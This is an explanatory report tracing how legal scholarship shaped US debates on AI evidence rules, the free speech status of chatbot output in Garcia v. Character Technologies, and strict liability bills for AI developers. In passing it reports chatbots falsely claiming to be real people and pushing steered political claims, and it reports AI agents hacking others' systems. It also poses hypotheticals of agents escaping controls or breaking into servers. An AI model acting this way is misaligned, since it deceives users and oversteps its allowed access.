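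Although the article came first, there is little evidence that the committee took the jury warning from it. Capra wrote only that the article's idea "tracks" wording the committee had tentatively approved in November 2025. Judges have long warned jurors about particular kinds of evidence, so the members could easily have thought of this warning themselves.

In other places Capra used scholarship to defend a position he already held. The Mitchell Hamline article, by Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney, considered AI evidence under *Daubert* and argued that good test results could make up for the lack of an explanation. Capra added a comment that this showed *Daubert* to be "a proper regulator of AI evidence", which was the premise of his draft. When a lawyer objected that the existing authentication rules already ensured reliability, Capra cited an article by Edward Imwinkelried, a law professor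 who had criticised one of those rules, 901(b)(9), as misplaced. Authentication concerns only whether evidence is what the party offering it says it is. The committee was more careful about changing that rule. According to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an October 2025 memo warned that abolishing it could create problems for simpler machine evidence.

The memo also reproduces a mistake by Jurs and DeVito, who describe an image classifier that told huskies from wolves by looking for snow, because the huskies tended to have snow behind them. In the well-known 2016 experiment by Marco Ribeiro and colleagues, the snow was behind the wolves, and the researchers had deliberately chosen such pictures to produce a bad classifier. The mistake doesn't affect the legal argument, but it is now in the papers of a federal rules committee. The memo also gives almost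 the same three-part definition of explainability, word for word, under both law review articles. The later article was probably quoting the earlier one, and the quotation marks were lost at some point.

Professors who wrote or spoke to the committee directly may have had more effect than those whose articles it summarised. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* singled out Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, whose recommendations "appeared especially influential". Roth testified at a hearing in January 2026 and sent a letter in February. She suggested replacing "machine-generated evidence" with "computer-generated conclusions", to make clear that the rule didn't cover everything a computer produces. She also told critics who feared that the rule would let in AI evidence without an expert that courts could already admit it that way. Another commenter,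 Curtis Karnow, recommended his own article on how lawyers might cross-examine a machine.

### The rule's status in late 2026

The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The comment period ran from August 2025 to February 2026. Capra counted 59 comments on the rule. Three supported it without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. (The other two are one that hardly discussed the rule and one that the memo's breakdown leaves out.)

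Many critics thought that "machine-generated" could cover ordinary emails and spreadsheets. Capra replied that the rule applied only to output equivalent to an expert's opinion, but so many lawyers had misread it that the wording was plainly a problem. The American Civil Liberties Union otherwise favoured the rule but, like some others, wanted it to require an expert every time. The Federal Magistrate Judges Association preferred to wait to see what difficulties AI evidence caused, because the technology was changing so quickly.

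At its May 2026 meeting, the committee decided not to send proposed Rule 707 forward. Bloomberg Law calculated in *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) that no version could now take effect for more than three years. An amendment to Rule 609, on the use of past convictions at trial, had gone out for comment at the same time as Rule 707 and drawn very favourable responses. The committee recommended that amendment to the next body up for final approval (Furman, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, 2026).

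The committee then scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether Rule 707 and a separate draft on deepfakes were needed, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. The group had opposed the published version of Rule 707. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Rule 707 has not become law, and its prospects are poor.

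Scholars are already proposing replacements. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, has an article forthcoming in the *Harvard Law Review*, and Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) reproduces the abstract. Bellin notes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. If a person had told the officer the same thing, the rule against hearsay would generally bar the testimony, because witnesses usually can't repeat what someone else said outside court. Bellin would extend that rule to AI statements and use its existing exceptions to decide which ones a jury may hear.

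## Is a chatbot's output speech? From law journals to a Florida court

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech. If it fully protects what chatbots write, courts could strike down many laws meant to stop AI models from producing dangerous material. Law professors were already debating whether it does when the question came before a federal judge in Florida in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Many of the court documents in that case are public, so readers can try to trace how much of the professors' work reached the judge.

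### What is at stake for safety law

Suppose a state forbids AI companies to let their models produce instructions for making a pandemic virus. If those instructions are protected speech, the law restricts speech because of its content, and courts will usually apply strict scrutiny. The state then has to show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Under another test, from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a state can punish someone for encouraging a crime only if the speaker intends to cause lawless action that is imminent and likely. A virus could take months to make, so a court might not regard the harm as imminent.

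If the explanation is nobody's speech, the state needs only a reasonable ground for its law. Salib thought some narrow safety laws might survive strict scrutiny, though even that was uncertain, and argued that laws narrowed for that purpose would provide much less safety. Whether a chatbot's output is speech also matters in private lawsuits, because courts treat an order to pay damages for speech as a state restriction on it.

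Salib also argued that effective safety laws must limit what models produce. That is probably too strong, since a state can require companies to protect a model from theft or report accidents without regulating its output. But a law against models explaining how to make a virus, or a lawsuit over what a chatbot told someone, inevitably raises the question of whether the output is speech.

### Salib's case that nobody is speaking

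When Salib wrote his article, most of the scholarship he found supported protection, though scholars disagreed about whose speech the output was. He considered four possible speakers and rejected them all.

| Possible speaker | Scholars who had suggested it | Salib's reply |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo | Developers build a model to produce almost anything, not to convey a message of their own |
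| The user | Cass Sunstein | Users want an answer, joke or poem that they haven't already thought of |
| The AI system | Toni Massaro and Helen Norton, as a possibility | The Constitution currently gives speech rights only to humans, and not even to most humans outside the United States |
| The company that owns it | Sunstein, among others | A company's speech rights come from the people in it, and none of them is speaking |

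Salib's reply about developers depends on the fact that nobody writes a language model's answers the way a video game designer can write a character's lines. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and developers can't read those weights well enough to predict what it will write. Salib gave the example of asking a model for its favourite number. It could give infinitely many answers, and its developers would disagree with nearly all of them. He compared developers to parents, who greatly influence how a child talks but aren't the speakers of what the child says.

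Salib concluded that the First Amendment would still limit censorship of chatbots, because people have an interest in reading what a model writes and use models as tools for their own speech, for example as editors. It gives some protection to listening and to tools such as loudspeakers, but courts apply less demanding tests to laws that burden speech only indirectly. On this view, lawmakers would have considerable freedom to write safety rules but would still need to justify them.

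The reply about developers is weakest where a company has deliberately steered its model. The Center for Democracy & Technology and Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025), which the two digital rights groups filed later in the Florida case, lists several ways to do this. Developers choose the training data, write rules about what the model should say, and hire people to rate its draft answers. A company could tell these raters to score answers that criticise abortion highly. The groups also describe how the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, because programmers had instructed it to emphasise the subject.

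A human message is easy to identify in the South African example, but much harder to identify when a company has only decided that its chatbot should be friendly. The dispute is therefore partly about how specific a human choice must be before the result counts as that person's speech. The two groups pointed out that the Supreme Court had recognised cable companies' speech interests in choosing channels, although the companies didn't control every word on them. That precedent helps developers, but a cable company at least chooses among programmes that other people have made.

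### The case from listeners and users

Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson made the opposing case in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), a short essay in the *Journal of Free Speech Law*. Volokh and Lemley are law professors, and Henderson is a computer scientist who also worked on *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*. They agreed with Salib that current AI programs have no rights of their own. They thought the creators' rights might protect the output, but put more weight on users' rights to read it and to speak with its help.

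Salib's introduction, however, presents the essay mainly as an argument for creators' and companies' rights. A judge's clerk who knew only this description could miss the essay's main argument.

The argument from listeners' rights is powerful because it doesn't require anyone to be speaking. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), which the two digital rights groups cited, the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it. The Court relied on the rights of the Americans receiving the mail, not those of the foreign governments that sent it. If Americans have a right to read a foreign government's propaganda, they arguably have a right to read a chatbot's answer about history or medicine.

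The argument from users' right to speak covers people who use a model to write a campaign leaflet, a sermon or a letter to a neighbour. If a government could freely restrict the model's output, it could make all of these harder to write. For example, it could forbid chatbots from helping anyone criticise the president, while leaving people free to do so unaided.

The two sides agree on more than Salib's title suggests. Both think that users have First Amendment interests and that the machine has no rights. They disagree about how much protection those interests deserve, and therefore how much evidence a government would need to defend a safety law. *Lamont* is a difficult precedent for Salib on that question because the listeners won the case.

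### A mother's lawsuit

Character.AI is an app for chatting with AI-generated characters, many based on fiction. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, spent months talking to characters from *Game of Thrones* and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google. She alleged that the app was defective, that the defendants had been negligent, and that the characters misled users by insisting they were real people.

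The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case before hearing any evidence. In a motion quoted in O'Shea's *Artificial Intelligence, Free Speech, and Corporate Constitutional Rights*, the company argued that the court didn't need to decide who was speaking because the public had a right to receive information. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson had made a similar argument about listeners. The company also had many precedents on its side, according to *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, because courts had often used the First Amendment to dismiss similar claims against media companies.

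Garcia replied that listeners' rights depend on a human speaker, and that none of the people in the case had claimed the chatbot's words as their own. She argued that the output was "probabilistic computations" rather than speech, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*.

The University of Colorado's technology law clinic filed an amicus brief supporting Garcia on 31 March 2025, on behalf of three youth organisations, including Encode. Five law students drafted it under the supervision of the clinic's director, Vivek Krishnamurthy. According to Grigic's *TLPC Files Amicus Brief in First U.S. Case*, the brief argued that the chatbot's output lacked human intent and expressive purpose, and that the First Amendment, like copyright law, should not protect works that no human created. It also argued that it was too early to dismiss the case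 because the free speech question depended on facts.

The students explained the technology with a simple example, which O'Shea quotes. A model asked to complete "Today, I walked my" is far more likely to write "dog" than "iguana" because "dog" makes the more common phrase, not because the model knows what walking a dog is like. This is a fair introduction to how a model chooses words, but it doesn't settle the legal question, because a reader can learn something from a sentence however the machine produced it. That is why the company relied on the rights of listeners.

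### Judge Conway's order

In an *Order* (2025) signed on 20 May, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of Garcia's claims to continue but dismissed the one for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' free speech rights, as a court had let a beer seller rely on the rights of young male customers in an earlier case. But the company still had to show that the chatbot's output was speech, and it had argued this mainly by comparing the output to video game characters and social media. Conway wanted to know how they were alike. The Supreme Court had protected video games because they communicate ideas through devices such as plot and dialogue. She thought the company had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) were speech.

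She then turned to *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about state laws restricting how social media platforms moderate posts. The majority treated a platform's choice of posts as expressive. In a concurring opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human being would still have made an expressive choice if a platform told an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let the tool decide what was hateful. Barrett didn't answer, but Conway thought Character.AI's output resembled this example, and she was "not prepared" to hold that it was speech at this stage.

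Conway therefore left open whether chatbot output is speech. The company could raise the question again once there was evidence about how its system worked and how much control its staff had over the characters.

Her ruling on product liability was more definite. Florida makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, so an injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. The company argued that Character.AI was a service. Conway held that it was a product for claims about the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it. This distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot because giving characters human mannerisms affects both the app's design and the words it produces. Some product liability bills would settle by statute whether AI systems are products.

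### The scholarship in the court papers

The 49-page order cites one law review article, which Conway used for a definition. The two amicus briefs that criticised the order the following month made equally little use of legal scholarship. The table lists the academic articles and papers that the three documents cite.

| Document | Academic work | What it was used for |
|---|---|---|
| Conway's order | Harry Surden in the *Fordham Law Review* | Defining large language models |
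| Conway's order | Emily Bender and colleagues' "Stochastic Parrots" conference paper, quoted from Garcia's complaint | Describing warnings by Google employees |
| Brief by the Center for Democracy & Technology and Electronic Frontier Foundation | Long Ouyang and colleagues' preprint on training models with human feedback | Explaining how people shape a model's answers |
| The same brief | An article in *Practical Theology* about preachers and language models | Showing that people use chatbots to write sermons |
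| Brief by FIRE, a free speech group | Jeff Kosseff in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* | Explaining the effect of an early ruling on internet law |

None of these documents cites Salib, or Volokh, Lemley and Henderson. The second article's absence from the briefs is more surprising, because both groups wanted the court to treat chatbot output as speech. They presumably thought Supreme Court decisions would carry more weight with a judge, as they usually do.

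The briefs also lacked the months of checking that a law review article receives. Where the digital rights groups described ELIZA, an early chatbot, their footnote cited a newspaper article about AI tools that rate images of women as sexual. The footnotes probably got out of order. The mistake doesn't affect the argument, but a law review's student cite-checkers would probably have caught it.

On product liability, the order relied on precedent and on the Restatements, the American Law Institute's summaries of judge-made law. Conway cited them on what counts as a product, when a company is liable for a component, and when one company is liable for helping another. Professors write much of the Restatements, so legal scholarship did reach the order through them. The institute's unfinished principles on AI liability could eventually reach judges the same way.

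The technical paper helped Garcia's case more than any law review article did. Bender and colleagues had warned that people tend to read meaning and intention into text from language models. Garcia quoted the warning in her complaint to show that people at Google knew of the danger. Conway relied on the allegations about Google's internal research when she let Garcia pursue the claim that Google had knowingly helped the company distribute a defective product. Conway also repeated the complaint's phrase about users ascribing "too much meaning" to the text when she described the alleged defect.

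The paper came up again in September 2025, when Garcia's lawyers filed a declaration by Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote the paper and had co-led an AI ethics team at Google. The declaration, an exhibit to Garcia (2025), *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, quotes a passage warning of extreme harm from applications that convincingly imitate people. The lawyers described this as a warning about releasing language models in general, which is broader than what the passage says. The passage itself would have supported their case at least as well, because Character.AI was designed to imitate people.

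### Testing for influence

Salib's article passes the first of the three tests of influence because it appeared in 2024, before both the clinic's brief and Conway's order. It does worse on the second, which requires distinctive content. Like Salib, the clinic argued that no human was expressing anything, but this is the obvious argument for anyone who wants to deny that a chatbot's output is speech. Conway didn't discuss Salib's more distinctive proposal, that courts should give the output a lower level of protection, as something worth listening to or a tool for speech.

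Salib and Conway also had different reasons for denying rights to the machine itself. Salib based his on who can hold constitutional rights, while Conway cited a 1983 decision about Blackie the Talking Cat, whose owners had objected to buying a business licence for his performances. The court in that case noted that Blackie was not a "person" protected by the Bill of Rights.

The third test is whether a person or document carried the idea, and the clinic's brief is the best candidate. Encode's *Youth Advocacy Organizations File Brief in Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) mentions First Amendment scholars who had called the question unanswered, so the youth groups knew some of the scholarship. Encode had also sponsored California's SB 1047 with the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which Salib advises, so someone involved may plausibly have known the article. But even a citation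 to Salib in the brief would show only that his work reached the court's files, because Conway mentioned the brief just once, in a list of filings.

The case that the brief itself influenced Conway is stronger. She had the brief, which asked her not to decide too early, and she didn't. The students also wrote that language models "string together words", almost the same phrase Conway used. O'Shea concluded that Conway had evidently taken the brief to heart.

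That goes further than the evidence. People often describe language models as stringing words together, and Garcia's lawyers made similar arguments about intention. Conway cited a ruling from the same federal district two months earlier for her decision to wait. The brief's most unusual argument, the comparison with copyright, doesn't appear in the order. The students may have helped persuade her, but she could have reached the same result from Garcia's papers and her own research.

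The essay by Volokh, Lemley and Henderson is also a weak candidate for the source of the company's motion. It came first and made a similar argument, but listeners' rights were well established in case law. Conway cited a 1979 Florida decision about the public's access to television programmes. A lawyer for the company could have written the motion without reading any scholarship on AI.

Scholars may have influenced the order in ways that left no trace. Volokh and Jane Bambauer, a law professor at the University of Florida, had discussed the case on their podcast about two weeks before the ruling, according to Volokh's introduction to Bambauer in *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*. A clerk could have listened to it or read any of the articles. Still, the visible evidence suggests that a few sentences by a Supreme Court justice affected the order more than several years of articles on the same question.

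### The critics and the settlement

Character Technologies asked Conway for permission to appeal immediately. A defendant usually has to wait until the end of a case to appeal, as FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains, but a judge can allow an earlier appeal on a debatable question of law if resolving it might shorten the case.

FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) supported the request and criticized Conway's reasoning. FIRE pointed out that Barrett had written only for herself and had said only that the First Amendment implications "might" be different. This is correct, although Conway had called Barrett's opinion "instructive", not binding. FIRE also objected that Conway had ignored developers' expressive choices. But it acknowledged in a footnote that the defendants had raised only users' rights, so Conway had little reason to consider those of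 developers.

FIRE's comparison with defamation is harder to answer. Several people have sued AI companies over false statements that chatbots made about them. Defamation requires a statement, so FIRE argued that if a chatbot's words can't be speech, they can't defame anyone either. A court could reply that words may injure someone without being protected by the First Amendment, but it would have to explain why the same sentence counts as a statement in one lawsuit and not in another.

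FIRE also warned that without protection, the government could require chatbots to omit the Tuskegee Airmen, the Black American pilots of the Second World War, from their answers about military history. This is a good objection to giving chatbot output no protection at all, but a weaker one to Salib's proposal, because a court would still protect a student's interest in receiving the answer. Neither Conway nor FIRE discussed this middle position, although it would have addressed some of the concerns on both sides.

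Bambauer called the ruling important. Goldman (2025), in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, expected it to encourage more lawsuits. Goldman thought that either plaintiffs might win early rulings like this one but lose in the end, or their lawyers might overwhelm the AI industry.

The Garcia case did neither. The parties settled in January 2026, and *When Chatbots Talk*, by midwesterncitizen, reports that similar suits in Florida, New York, Colorado and Texas were settled along with it. The settlement left Conway's order as one trial judge's ruling, which other courts may follow but don't have to. FIRE had argued that early rulings on new technology can last for decades, citing a 1997 decision on websites' liability for what their users post. But that decision came from an appeals court, so it had more authority from the start.

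In September 2025, Garcia had meanwhile asked a Senate subcommittee to make clear that companies can't use the First Amendment as a defence for child exploitation through AI products. Her written testimony included Conway's order and Gebru's declaration as exhibits, so a warning from a machine-learning conference reached senators through a lawsuit, without any of its authors having to testify.

### The next case

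The free speech dispute has since extended to AI disclosure law. In *xAI v. Bonta*, before the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court, Musk's AI company is challenging a California statute that requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data. The company argues that the state is forcing it to speak and to give away trade secrets.

The case concerns what a company must disclose, so the court could decide it without saying whether a chatbot's output is speech. The case still matters for AI safety because many proposals depend on making developers publish information about their models. Even if every court accepted Salib's argument about outputs, a law professor who wants companies to publish their safety tests would have to answer the compelled-speech objection.

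## Liability for AI harm: from tort scholarship to bills

Garcia's product claims against Character Technologies went ahead partly because Florida makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were careful. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants to go further. He proposes that developers of frontier AI pay for the harm their systems cause, however careful they were, and pay extra to account for disasters too large for anyone to compensate. Lawmakers in Rhode Island have twice introduced bills with a form of strict liability for AI developers, but without the extra payments. Weil publicly supported the 2025 version.

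### What a developer pays under each rule

Under negligence, an injured person must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Under strict liability, the person need only prove that the developer's system caused the injury. A hypothetical example with invented figures shows why the difference can matter. A developer is about to release an AI agent that could cause an accident costing outsiders $100 million, and it has three options.

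| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of the accident | Expected harm | Cost plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | $10m | $10m |
| Standard testing | $2m | 4% | $4m | $6m |
| Standard testing and a new monitoring method | $3m | 1% | $1m | $4m |

Testing and monitoring together are best for society because they have the lowest total expected cost, shown in the last column. A strictly liable developer would choose them because it must pay for any accident and so bears that whole cost itself.

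Under negligence, the developer's choice depends on what an injured person could prove. A developer that did no testing would probably lose in court, so it buys the standard tests. To win against a developer that had tested, the injured person would have to show that a reasonable company would also have used the new monitoring method. That may be impossible if no competitor uses the method and only the developer's engineers know how well it works. The developer can then stop at $2 million and expect to owe nothing, so spending another $1 million on monitoring would not save it any money.

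If the court were perfectly informed, both rules would lead to the same spending. But under negligence, outsiders would still bear the remaining $1 million of expected harm, so the developer could ignore it when deciding whether to release the agent.

### Charging for a disaster before it happens

Weil's summary of his article, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, faults current American law mainly for requiring provable negligence and for greatly limiting punitive damages. Courts usually reserve these payments, which go beyond compensation, for malicious or reckless conduct.

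Weil proposes strict liability to address the problem of proof. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares developing frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. Courts already apply strict liability to uncommon activities that can seriously endanger others even when done carefully.

Strict liability can't deal with the largest risks on its own, because a developer can't pay more than it has, and it would pay nothing after a disaster that killed everyone. Suppose an AI agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs $10 trillion, for an expected harm of $100 million. If the developer's assets and insurance come to $10 billion, its expected payment is only $100,000, so it has little financial reason to spend more than that on preventing the disaster.

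Weil would use punitive damages to "pull forward" the missing liability into accidents small enough to compensate. Suppose the agent has a 10 percent chance of escaping its controls and damaging a hospital's computers, revealing the same fault that could cause the disaster. If a court added $1 billion to the hospital's compensation, the developer's expected cost would rise by $100 million, the same as the expected harm from the disaster, which would give it a reason to fix the fault.

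A developer might prevent small accidents without making a disaster any less likely. Weil acknowledged this problem in the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He answered that the damages formula should give heavy weight to how much preventing a particular kind of accident also reduces the uninsurable risk. Punitive damages would therefore be large if an agent evaded its controls and almost zero if it gave a customer the wrong delivery date.

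Weil also conceded that the scheme would work badly if developers expected few near misses. If the chance of the hospital accident were 0.1 percent instead of 10 percent, the punitive damages would have to be $100 billion, ten times what the company could pay.

Courts would also need an estimate of the disaster's probability, and nobody has a reliable one. If one expert said 1 in 10,000 and another said 1 in a million, the damages in the hospital's case would be $10 billion by the first estimate and $100 million by the second. Judges may well hesitate to let a jury choose between those figures.

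### Causation, insurance and the case for negligence

Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless but still has to prove causation. If a criminal writes malware with help from a chatbot, a textbook and a search engine, the victim has to show that the chatbot made a difference. Weil's proposal doesn't solve this problem. It works better when an AI agent causes the harm itself, because the victim has to show only what the agent did, not what its engineers should have done differently.

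Insurance is another difficulty. *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, an article summarised on the American Law Institute's website The ALI Adviser, acknowledges that many scholars favour strict liability because the workings of AI systems are hard to examine in court. It argues that these scholars overlook how much it would raise the cost of compensating people through insurance. One likely reason for the higher cost is that a patient's health insurer can pay for treatment without a lawsuit, while a developer's liability insurer will often pay only after lawyers have argued about the cause.

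The largest AI risks may be uninsurable. In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The complaint began a lawsuit against Anthropic and other developers.

Weil accepts that some risks are uninsurable and designed his punitive damages proposal for them. According to the Harvard College notice for his February 2026 talk, he would also require developers to carry insurance in amounts that rise with their models' dangerous capabilities. These measures would make developers bear more of the risk, but they wouldn't make ordinary accidents cheaper to compensate.

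Ketan Ramakrishnan, the Yale law professor who co-wrote *Law-Following AI*, prefers negligence as the main basis for suing AI developers. The abstract of his *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* offers a "qualified defense" of this approach and calls negligence the common law's broadest and most flexible claim. In a 2024 Lawfare article, Ramakrishnan, Matthew van der Merwe and Markus Anderljung argued that tort law should mostly fill gaps until the government introduces proper regulation.

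Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability addresses the main policy problem directly. The earlier example supports this, because a strictly liable developer buys the new monitoring method even if no regulator has heard of it. But a regulator can act before anyone is hurt, which matters most for the disasters Weil fears and those that give no warning.

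The industry's argument for negligence is partly mistaken. Gilrein (2026), testifying for the technology industry group TechNet against one of the Rhode Island bills, said that imposing liability regardless of care would remove the incentive to invest in safety. In the example, however, a strictly liable developer has an incentive to invest in monitoring because it lowers the developer's expected costs from $6 million to $4 million. Gilrein's stronger point was that strict liability is usually for inherently dangerous activities, while people in nearly every sector of the economy use general-purpose AI. Few companies train frontier models, so Weil's comparison with dynamite works better for training them than for using them.

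### What Rhode Island's bills kept

In January 2025, Representative Carson and two cosponsors introduced H 5224, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure*, in the Rhode Island General Assembly. The bill would have made developers of the largest models "strictly liable" for some injuries to people who weren't using them. Carson and three colleagues introduced a rewritten version, H 8052, under the same title in February 2026. The table compares both bills with what Weil has proposed.

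| Element | Weil | 2025 bill | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability even if the developer was careful | Yes | Yes, if a human who acted as the AI did would have committed a tort or crime | Yes, with the same condition |
| AI systems covered | Frontier AI | Models above a compute and cost threshold | Any AI system |
| Punitive damages for near misses | Yes | No | No |
| Compulsory insurance | Yes, rising with dangerous capabilities | No | No |

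The condition about human conduct makes the bills' strict liability much narrower than the rule for dynamite. Someone who blasts rock pays for the damage even if nobody was careless. Under the Rhode Island bills, the developer pays only if the AI system behaved in a way that would be negligent, intentionally wrongful or criminal in a human adult. The developer is then liable much as an employer is, who has to pay for an employee's carelessness even if the employer was careful.

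Suppose a company asks an AI agent to collect overdue invoices, and the agent breaks into a customer's server to find them. A human who did this would commit a crime, so the developer could be liable. Under the 2025 bill, the developer wouldn't be liable if the company had intended the break-in or could reasonably have anticipated it. Crimes and torts often require a particular state of mind, so both bills require the court to consider what a human acting the same way would have been thinking. If a human would have meant to break in, the court presumes that the agent did too, unless the evidence persuades it otherwise. The developer can't avoid liability by arguing that machines have no mental states.

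This provision was probably the bills' most useful contribution, because it lets judges apply old legal concepts to a machine without first deciding whether it can think.

### Who wrote the Rhode Island bill?

AXRP discussed Weil's article in April 2024, nine months before the 2025 bill. The sponsors' press release, published by the Rhode Island General Assembly, quotes Weil calling the bill "balanced" and "innovation-friendly". This shows that he endorsed the bill, but not that he wrote any of it. He regularly advises legislators, so he may well have had a larger role.

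The text of Rhode Island's 2025 bill provides better evidence of another source, SB 1047, the California safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The Rhode Island bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, and its definition matches SB 1047's almost word for word. Its drafters must have worked from that bill or a text copied from it. Their version also has a gap, which was probably a mistake. A copy of a covered model that someone had fine-tuned for $5 million would fit neither of the bill's two definitions unless it was also combined with other software.

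The Rhode Island bills include strict liability, an old idea that many people besides Weil have suggested for AI. They leave out punitive damages for near misses, the most distinctive part of his article, which would have been much stronger evidence that the drafters had used it. The drafters may have left them out to make the bills easier to pass. Weil writes in his summary that most objections to his proposals come from people who doubt either that AI could cause a catastrophe or that a legislature would adopt the proposals. The Rhode Island bills suggest that the doubts about legislatures were justified.

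### The 2026 rewrite

The 2026 bill covers far more developers than the 2025 version. It has no compute threshold, so a university student who fine-tunes a small open model would count as a developer. It also lets users sue, but developers still wouldn't be liable for harm that a user caused intentionally or carelessly.

But the rewrite also gives developers stronger defences, which could leave some injured people worse off, although the bill is meant to help them. In the 2025 bill, a developer could defeat a strict liability claim by proving that its model had met the standard of care for a human doing the same job. The 2026 bill makes this an "absolute defense" against every kind of claim, including claims under existing law. For example, a developer might skip an inexpensive test that would have revealed a fault in its medical model, and the model might then miss a tumour that a careful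 doctor could also have missed. The patient could sue over the skipped test under ordinary negligence law, but under the 2026 bill the developer could avoid liability by proving that the model had performed as well as a careful doctor.

The drafters also deleted the definitions of "covered model" and "covered model derivative" but left both terms in the defences. A court would have to guess whether the defences applied to every AI system or only to the large models covered by the previous year's bill.

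At least one opponent, the Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026), seems to have relied on the previous year's bill. It wrote to the House Judiciary Committee on 26 March that H 8052 created "strict liability" for developers of "certain" models for harm to non-users. That describes the 2025 bill, whereas the 2026 text doesn't use the word "strictly", covers all models and isn't limited to non-users. Gilrein of TechNet addressed the new text more closely, objecting that its broad definition of a developer would discourage open-source AI.

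The 2025 proposal made little progress. A Senate committee recommended holding the companion bill for further study on 18 March 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 358* (2025). Rhode Island committees often use this procedure to set bills aside without voting them down.

### Congress turns to liability

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over unsafe designs or inadequate warnings. Both grounds for suing come from product liability law, which the American Law Institute's Restatements helped to organise. The bill draws more on that tradition than on scholarship about catastrophic AI risk.

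Interest in liability grew in the autumn of 2026, after AI agents had hacked other organisations' systems that summer. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, thought existing liability laws would work better than new rules. Legal experts doubted that those laws were strong enough, and few precedents addressed how to divide responsibility between a developer and its customer.

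The main federal law against hacking requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts on its own. Weil, by then at the University of Houston, said that an agent could act in ways that would be criminal if a person did the same, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Rhode Island's presumption about mental states would help fill this gap.

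Members of Congress proposed different standards. The bill by Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities, a standard close to negligence. The liability would be both criminal and civil, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Another group of senators was discussing a duty of care for AI companies, also a negligence concept. Their draft would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Depending on its wording, it could override a law like Rhode Island's before any court had applied it.

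Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act comes closest to Weil's position. It would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue. As Stanciuc describes them, neither Trahan's bill nor Hawley and Murphy's includes punitive damages for near misses.

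Trahan's staff could easily have known Weil's work, since reporters were quoting him on the same subject that week. But courts have applied strict liability to dangerous activities since the 19th century, so the bill's resemblance to his work is weak evidence that they borrowed the idea from him. The hacking incidents explain the bill's timing better than Weil's article, which had been available for more than two years. If scholarship influenced these bills, it probably gave congressional staff a rule to use once they had decided to act.

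### The American Law Institute's slower route

Judges can change liability law without waiting for a legislature, and they often look to the American Law Institute for guidance. Strict liability for defective products is one of the clearest examples of scholarship becoming law through the institute. The law professor William Prosser argued for it in the *Yale Law Journal* in 1960. He was also the institute's reporter for torts, in charge of drafting its summary of tort law, the Restatement. The version published in 1965 included a strict liability rule, section 402A, and courts in most states soon adopted some version of that rule.

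The institute's project on AI could give its reporters, Geistfeld and Ramakrishnan, similar influence, but they are more cautious about strict liability than Weil is. If the final text reflects Ramakrishnan's published work, it will rely mainly on negligence. But the institute doesn't have to agree with its reporters, and the website that summarises their articles carries a disclaimer that its posts may not represent the institute's position.

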